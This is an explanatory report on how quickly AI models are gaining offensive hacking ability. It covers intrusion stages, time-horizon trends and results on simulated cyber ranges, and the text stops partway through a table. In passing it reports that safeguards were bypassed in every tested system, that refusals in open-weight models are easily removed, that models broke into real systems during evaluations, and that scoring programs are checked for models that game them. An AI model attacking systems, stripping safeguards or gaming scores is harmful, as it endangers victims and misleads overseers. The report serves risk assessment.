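# How fast AI models are learning to hack, and why information, national security and finance are most exposed

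## How AI-enabled attacks work and what counts as exposure

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses an AI model for some or all of the work of attacking computer systems or the people who depend on them. The model may draft a deceptive email, search a program for errors or operate a stolen account. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, judged it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups' work. The agency does not expect AI to change these groups' goals much.

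Concern has grown with the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023, and half the time two years later. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, ranked information, national security and finance as the most exposed of 14 sectors.

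### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, and let it act in many steps without a person directing each one. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. Scaffolds greatly affect test results. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one for hacking tasks and raised a model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model.

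Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write on one task and so caps its effort and cost. (A token is a word or part of one.) The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that its unimproved scaffold needed. A test score therefore depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model, and a low score may only mean that the budget was too small.

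Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that make a deployed model refuse harmful requests or limit its help with them. They slow misuse more than they prevent it. By late 2025, the institute had found a way around the safeguards in every system it had tested, though some took minutes and others took many hours of expert work. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer.

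### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides it into seven, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has a more detailed list of 15 goals that an intruder may pursue along the way. Five stages are enough to follow a typical case, such as an intrusion at Tarnfield Hosting, an invented company with 300 employees that rents out servers and storage. Its customers include a bank, a defence ministry and a newspaper group.

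The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works at Tarnfield, which of its machines face the open internet and what software they run. Much of this information is public, and models are good at the reading and sorting needed to collect it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. For reconnaissance, people had asked models about publicly reported flaws and about their targets' staff and infrastructure. An agent can also do some of this work alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments published in February 2026, cites laboratory studies in which AI systems independently probed networks for weaknesses.

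The next stage is initial access, getting into the network. Suppose the program Tarnfield's staff use to log in from home contains a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use. To get in, the intruder needs an exploit, a working method that turns the flaw into access or control. The program's maker can release a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, but the patch protects Tarnfield only once Tarnfield installs it. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, or has not yet had time to fix, is a zero-day. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from New Zealand's NCSC traces the name to the number of days that defenders and developers have known about the flaw.

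Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and intruders often break in without one. The British NCSC found that even state-linked groups often got in because victims had not installed an available patch in time, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Other intruders log in with a leaked password or trick an employee into giving them access.

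Models can help with all of these routes. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally broke into real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

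The intruder now controls, say, one support worker's laptop, which is seldom the target. The next step is lateral movement, which MITRE's *Lateral Movement* defines as exploring the network and passing through a series of machines and accounts to reach the target. The support worker's account can open the company directory, but the intruder needs higher privileges, such as an administrator's, to read customers' stored data. Intruders usually gain these privileges through further flaws or loose settings, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA explains in *Credential Access (TA0006)*. Higher privileges give access to more machines, which may hold more passwords, so the intruder tends to alternate between moving and gaining privileges.

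Agents used to fail at this long middle part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Evaluators test this stage on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack and defence exercises. On one of the UK institute's ranges in 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the opening steps but rarely the harder ones. KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that by 1 December 2026 two models had solved the institute's hardest range, in which the designers had planted no flaws.

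The last stage is theft or damage. At Tarnfield, the intruder might copy the bank's customer records or lock its servers with ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to files until the victim pays. Rodriguez and colleagues list cases in which people used AI to find sensitive documents in large collections and to automate the copying of email from hijacked accounts.

An agent can therefore carry out each of the five stages on its own under at least some test conditions, but as of February 2026 nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system ran from start to finish. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

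Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, says attack suits automation well because an exploit either works or does not, so an agent gets a clear signal after every attempt and can try again. Defence has no such signal, and a mistaken defensive step, such as a patch that cuts off remote access for all staff, can cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

### Intrusion, fraud and manipulation

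Breaking into Tarnfield's network is an intrusion, whereas deceiving someone into paying or giving access is fraud. A common form of fraud is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a trusted contact and asks an employee to transfer money. Criminals can use AI to add cloned voices and faked video to the written message. Documented victims range from executives who authorised transfers of millions to people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative.

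Manipulation targets a public, and its organised form is the influence operation, a covert attempt to change what that public believes or does. Influence operations often use disinformation, which New Zealand's NCSC defines as the deliberate spread of false and misleading information for a strategic purpose. Many researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by whether the audience knows what is being done to it, but they disagree about how to apply that test to a given message.

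One operation can combine all three. A message that tricks a Tarnfield employee into giving up a password is fraud, and the login that follows is an intrusion. If the intruder then leaks the newspaper group's private emails before an election, the theft becomes part of a manipulation campaign. But these attacks require different skills. Finding an error in a program takes coding skill that a convincing phone conversation doesn't require, so measurements of how fast AI is improving at hacking don't show how fast it is improving at persuasion.

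Organizations do not always group these risks the same way. The British NCSC's assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027 covers intrusion and explicitly excludes influence operations. MIT asked its experts about fraud and large-scale disinformation as separate risks, but grouped cyberattacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A high rating in that category may reflect concern about those weapons as much as about hacking.

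### Capability, use, exposure and harm

Discussions of AI and hacking often conflate capability, use, exposure and harm. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Use is what attackers do with it. Exposure is how easily an attack could reach a sector and how badly a successful one would hurt it. Harm is the resulting loss, whether in money, stolen secrets, interrupted services or public trust.

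The arithmetic of risk shows why they can move apart. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the expected harm from one type of attack is the number of attempts (N) multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with AI and the baseline without it:

$$\Delta H = (N_{AI} \times P_{AI} \times h_{AI}) - (N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0)$$

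In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on hosting companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. With AI, the attempts double and the success rate rises to 3%, which brings the total to $30 million. If the companies also use AI to find and patch their flaws, and the success rate falls to 1%, the total returns to $10 million even though the attackers' tools are far better than before. But if one of those 20 successes spreads from a host to its customers and costs $100 million, it outweighs the other 19 combined, which cost $9.5 million. The extra loss comes from the host's position and requires no further gain in the attacker's skill.

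A test score enters this formula only through N and P. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to turn test scores into estimates of risk. Its nine models each break a different type of attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. The estimates suggest that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets, for reasons that vary by type of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to use test results and incident reports in such estimates. The estimates are uncertain because they depend on uncertain judgements.

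Part of that uncertainty is about how capability translates into use. AI can give more people the skill for sophisticated attacks, or it can let skilled attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Rodriguez and colleagues call these capability uplift and throughput uplift, and argue that the main danger lies in reducing the effort attacks take, especially at stages that used to be slow or require rare expertise. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of work, including 80 to find a flaw and 2 to write a deceptive email. A model that takes over the email writing saves 2% of the work, while one that takes over finding the flaw saves 80%. Equal progress on two tests can therefore have very different effects on attacks, and a modest gain at a bottleneck may matter more than a large gain elsewhere.

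It is also uncertain how well defenders will respond. Martin reported that by November 2026 major software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, yet experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The agency believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can change them. Chismon, its technology officer, had written six weeks earlier that defenders cannot yet use AI as attackers can. The two views are compatible if the advantage depends on investment, as the agency says it does.

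### The three sectors

MIT adapted its sectors from the standard classification of North American industries. The information sector covers publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, and in practice also software, data hosting and online platforms. It therefore includes the systems that other sectors run on and the outlets where people get their news. The finance sector covers banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms and payment processors.

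In this classification, national security covers only the armed forces. Police, courts and civilian agencies belong to public administration, and power companies share a sector with trade and transport. If an attack blacked out a city, its direct victim, a power company, would fall outside national security, even though most people would see the attack as a national security matter.

MIT's experts rated each sector by both how much its people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems and how badly the sector would suffer if a given risk came about. This rating covers more than vulnerability to hacking. A bank, for example, could score high because its own AI makes poor lending decisions.

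The sectors overlap most at their suppliers. Tarnfield belongs to the information sector, but an intruder in its systems may reach both a bank's records and a defence ministry's files. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches many organisations through a supplier or software component they share. Comparisons between sectors therefore depend partly on whether statisticians count only the breached supplier, as one victim in information, or also count the victims in finance and national security.

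### Kinds of evidence

Timed tasks and simulated networks measure a model's hacking ability under controlled conditions. Timed tasks give a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish with a stated probability. Simulated networks test whether it can link the stages of an attack. Results from both can be too high if the model saw the test material in training, or too low if the testers use a poor scaffold. Success on an easier test also may not carry over to a harder one. In 2025, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one.

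Flaws found in real software show whether the skill carries over to programs that people depend on. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models indicate how long an ability remains available to only a few, and experiments on people test whether AI makes novices more capable or victims easier to deceive. Records of real attacks are the most direct evidence of use, but they include only attacks that somebody detected and chose to report, and an increase may reflect better detection. Experts can assess things that nobody has measured, such as the exposure of a whole sector, but their judgements depend on their own assumptions.

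## Timed tasks: the length of coding and hacking jobs models can finish

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need for the same work. This puts a five-minute puzzle and a ten-hour analysis of an unfamiliar program on the same scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since applied it to hacking, and estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months.

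### How to calculate a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to complete it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If three experts take 1, 2 and 4 hours, for example, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a quality tester took.

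The evaluators then run the models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate attempts per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers check the results for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program without doing the work.

Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones. METR therefore fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the probability of success P on a task that takes an expert a time d:

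$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 d)}}$$

Here h₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight. When d equals h₅₀, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

Under the formula, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.7 has a 33% chance of finishing an 8-hour task and an 80% chance of finishing a 1-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Horizons from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same success rate.

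The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

Here h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and T is the doubling time. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to models released between 2019 and March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. AISI also uses an exponential, but cautions that the curve is neither a forecast nor a law.

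A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

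METR also counts only work that people could not easily divide among themselves, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. An attacker can split some hacking jobs, such as checking thousands of machines for the same known flaw, among many copies of a model. Models with a short time horizon could still do a large amount of that kind of work.

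### Estimates for hacking

AISI calculates its horizons from a set of tasks it calls its narrow cyber suite. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Some tasks test reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), and others involve attacking web applications. AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon, and it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models face the same conditions.

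AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months, for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months. It measured this from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

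The difference between 8 and 4.7 months grows quickly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Starting from there, one year of growth gives:

$$16 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 45 \text{ minutes} \qquad\qquad 16 \times 2^{12/4.7} \approx 94 \text{ minutes}$$

After two years the slower trend reaches about 2 hours and the faster one about 9 hours, longer than a normal working day.

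The newest models in AISI's series had already exceeded this. Eight months of growth at the faster rate would raise 16 minutes to about 52. Within roughly that time, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more in the suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token cap. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate by early December 2026, although both developers have released stronger models since.

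A second set of estimates comes from outside government. In an early attempt from June 2025, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five existing collections of hacking tasks. It estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 5 months and had reached only 6 minutes for the best models of the time. Peters acknowledged clear limitations, including that each model got a single attempt.

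Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the work with ten professional security specialists and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the models' time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, reached roughly three hours at a 50% success rate. The horizon therefore doubled between eight and nine times in seven years, and at the recent pace about half of those doublings came in the last two years.

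Lyptus and AISI used different tasks, experts and success rates, but both found that the length of tasks models can finish had started doubling faster, about every five months. Both followed METR's approach, so any flaw in it affects both results, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different methods.

### Coding skill and hacking skill

METR's own series mainly covers software engineering and machine learning, with some security tasks. It is longer than the hacking series and has more recent updates. In the original version, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

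In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time over the whole period hardly changed. For models since 2023, however, it fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new collection better, but the models had not changed, so part of any measured trend depends on which tasks the evaluators choose.

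| Estimate | Skill | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | Software | 50% | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | Software | 50% | 4.3 months |
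| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | Software | 50% | 2.9 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results, models since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers skills that matter for AI research and adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time for task length as about 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

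Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models also fell short at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch gave six models, including two of the strongest then available, real tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of an employee.

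Much of this progress in coding should carry over to hacking. A hacker looking for a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a small program to test the guess, and fix that program when it doesn't work. Software engineers do much the same when debugging. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill.

Coding and hacking also suit the same kind of training. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with programs and exploits. Progress in hacking may therefore resemble progress in coding more than progress in work that depends on judgement. But parts of a real attack need judgement, such as deciding which stolen files to keep or when to stop to avoid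 being noticed.

Hacking horizons have grown at a similar rate to software horizons, but they are much shorter. In mid-2025 the best horizon in Peters's hacking tests was 6 minutes, while METR puts the software horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from that spring, at about 2 hours. Some of that gap comes from differences between the tests, but METR has also found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels in other fields. METR's newer results are therefore reasonable evidence that hacking ability has kept growing quickly since AISI's last estimate, but they can't be used to estimate the current hacking horizon.

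### The pace of progress at Anthropic

AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, which could shorten doubling times for every skill, including hacking. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

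Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That lower figure could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent gains look too large, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

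METR attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

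Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and describes the calculation as very uncertain.

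None of this measures hacking directly. If hacking progress also doubled in speed, AISI's doubling time would shrink from 4.7 months to 2.35, and a 16-minute horizon would reach 9 hours in one year instead of two. But simply applying METR's factor on top of AISI's results would be a mistake. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from the period of faster progress, so its jump above AISI's trend may be the same acceleration measured a second time. GPT-5.5, from a different company, made a similar jump.

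### Weaknesses of the method

The most pressing problem is that the tests have become too easy. A logistic curve can't show where a model's success starts to fall unless the model fails some tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, including the longest tasks, the data can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and the institute says its suite is at the limit of what it can measure. METR had the same problem when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update was partly a response to this problem.

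AISI keeps scores below that ceiling with the 2.5-million-token cap. It says that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But the cap also means that its figures understate what the models can do for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and still expects that more would help.

When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured. According to AISI, recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed cap keeps the comparison consistent but may make progress look slower than it is.

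The human times are also uncertain, partly because many are estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few human timings for the six longest. METR had human timings for 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January collection. METR's times may also overstate how long experts who already know a system would need, because the people it hires start each task with little background, as a new employee would.

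If every estimate of how long a task takes experts were twice the true time, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they do change it. Suppose a series shows the horizon rising from 30 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every 5 months. If the supposed 8-hour tasks really take experts 4 hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time is closer to 7 months. AISI accepts that its human times are imperfect but defends them as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

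The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks barely got harder for AI as human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

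In METR's trend since 2023, GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, was about an hour, so much of the rise between them fell in the range where each doubling is easier. Models have since kept up the pace on tasks where each doubling is harder, which makes the recent progress more impressive. Fithian did not analyse hacking separately, and AISI's tasks may not follow the same pattern.

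AISI's series also includes only a few models, so one unusual result could in principle produce the whole trend. To check, AISI recalculated the doubling time for models before Mythos Preview, leaving out a different model each time, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over about the same period.

These checks make it unlikely that a single model explains the speed-up. They are less useful for detecting problems with the tasks, because every recalculation used the same tasks and human times. If AISI has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, leaving out a model would not reveal it. The comparison with METR is more useful for this, since METR chose its own tasks and hired its own experts, though it also relied mostly on estimates for the longest ones. Horizons do seem to have been doubling in months rather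 than years, but the exact number of months is uncertain.

Even a perfectly measured horizon applies only to the kind of task tested. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. The solver knows that a way in exists, and nobody tries to stop the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that such tests also leave out any help AI gives defenders.

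These puzzles can be hard because of the skill they demand as well as their length. AISI also groups them by skill level, and before April 2025 no model could solve any at the expert level. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports average success rates on expert puzzles of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. So GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the time at this level, despite its almost perfect record on AISI's longest timed tasks.

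METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The drop in performance may be smaller for hacking than for most office work, because success is easy to check. But a real intruder has to complete many steps in a row, in a network that somebody may be monitoring. AISI acknowledges that its timed tasks cover only some of the skills needed for a real attack. It also tests models on simulated company networks, and is now adding active defenders to those tests.

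## Simulated networks: attacks carried out from start to finish

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network without human help. AISI has reported that models have fully solved three of them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted way in.

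### Why networks are harder than puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill, but to take over a company's network, an attacker has to plan ahead, complete dozens of steps on different machines and recover when something fails. Suppose an intruder at Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, finds a password on a support worker's laptop. The intruder still has to work out which machines it opens, which of them are worth entering, and what to do if it has expired.

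Even a low failure rate adds up over many steps. If an agent gets one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, its chance of completing them all is:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

The ability to recover makes a large difference. An agent that succeeds on only 80% of tries would complete fewer than one attack in a thousand with a single try per step. With up to three tries per step, it would complete about 77%:

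$$\left(1 - 0.2^{3}\right)^{32} \approx 0.77$$

This assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. An agent that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from extra tries. Models that do well on single tasks often can't put them in order or fix their own errors, according to *CyScenarioBench*, a test from the AI security company Irregular.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

For its earlier ranges, AISI's experts set up machines and services and planted a chain of flaws, where exploiting one leads to the next. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate sections of a network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its chain has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

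The agent starts with a connection to the network, so the range leaves out most of the work of initial access. According to The Decoder, the agent has no login details and must find flaws, steal passwords and move between machines. AISI counts the steps completed in each run and averages them over several runs. The count doesn't show why an agent stopped, which could be because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep up a long plan.

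AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the cap on its timed tasks. The total includes everything the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads its recent history before each action. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, the agent reaches the limit after about 1,000 actions. A full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85 at the developer's listed prices.

A model can't read 100 million tokens at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a near-identical setup in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary the model writes. An agent can therefore lose a password or an abandoned idea that its summary left out. It also gets no signal that it is on the right path. On The Last Ones, agents learned only whether they had completed the whole attack.

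### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had got furthest before Mythos Preview, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The comparison included nine models, going back to GPT-4o from 2024, and they kept making progress as their token budgets grew.

McFadyen and colleagues looked more closely at whether that progress was levelling off. They calculated how much each of five models gained as its budget doubled from 50 to 100 million tokens, and expressed it as a gain per tenfold increase:

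$$g = \frac{y(100\text{M}) - y(50\text{M})}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here y is the average share of steps completed, and g below 1 percentage point counts as a plateau. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run would have raised g to about 2 points, so a plateau means that no run completed another step with its last 50 million tokens.

Three of the five models were still improving when they reached the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had stopped improving, probably because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. A later version of Mythos Preview had also stopped, but only after completing most of the steps on average. Extra tokens do little for a model that is stuck or nearly finished.

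In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so much of the improvement in the average came from the three complete runs.

AISI then received a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10. With samples this small, even if the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

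A higher success rate also lowers the cost of a successful attack, even if the price of each run stays the same. An attacker pays for an average of about 3.3 runs per success when 3 in 10 runs succeed, but only about 1.7 when 6 in 10 do.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system. These systems use operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An attack on them can cause physical damage as well as data loss.

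The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary IT systems, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI points out that a new version of an existing model can change AISI's estimates as much as a new model can.

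AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access. They had no defensive software, nobody responded to the intrusion, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. After the April tests, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview was able to attack well-defended systems. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

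### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, in which designers work out how an attacker might get in and plan their defences around that.

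On the earlier ranges, the designers had built in a route through the network. On Zero Energy, AISI planted no route and tried to make the network secure, so any route had to come from a mistake the designers had missed. Real intruders usually have to rely on such mistakes too. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route of its own.

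AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
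|---|---|---|---|
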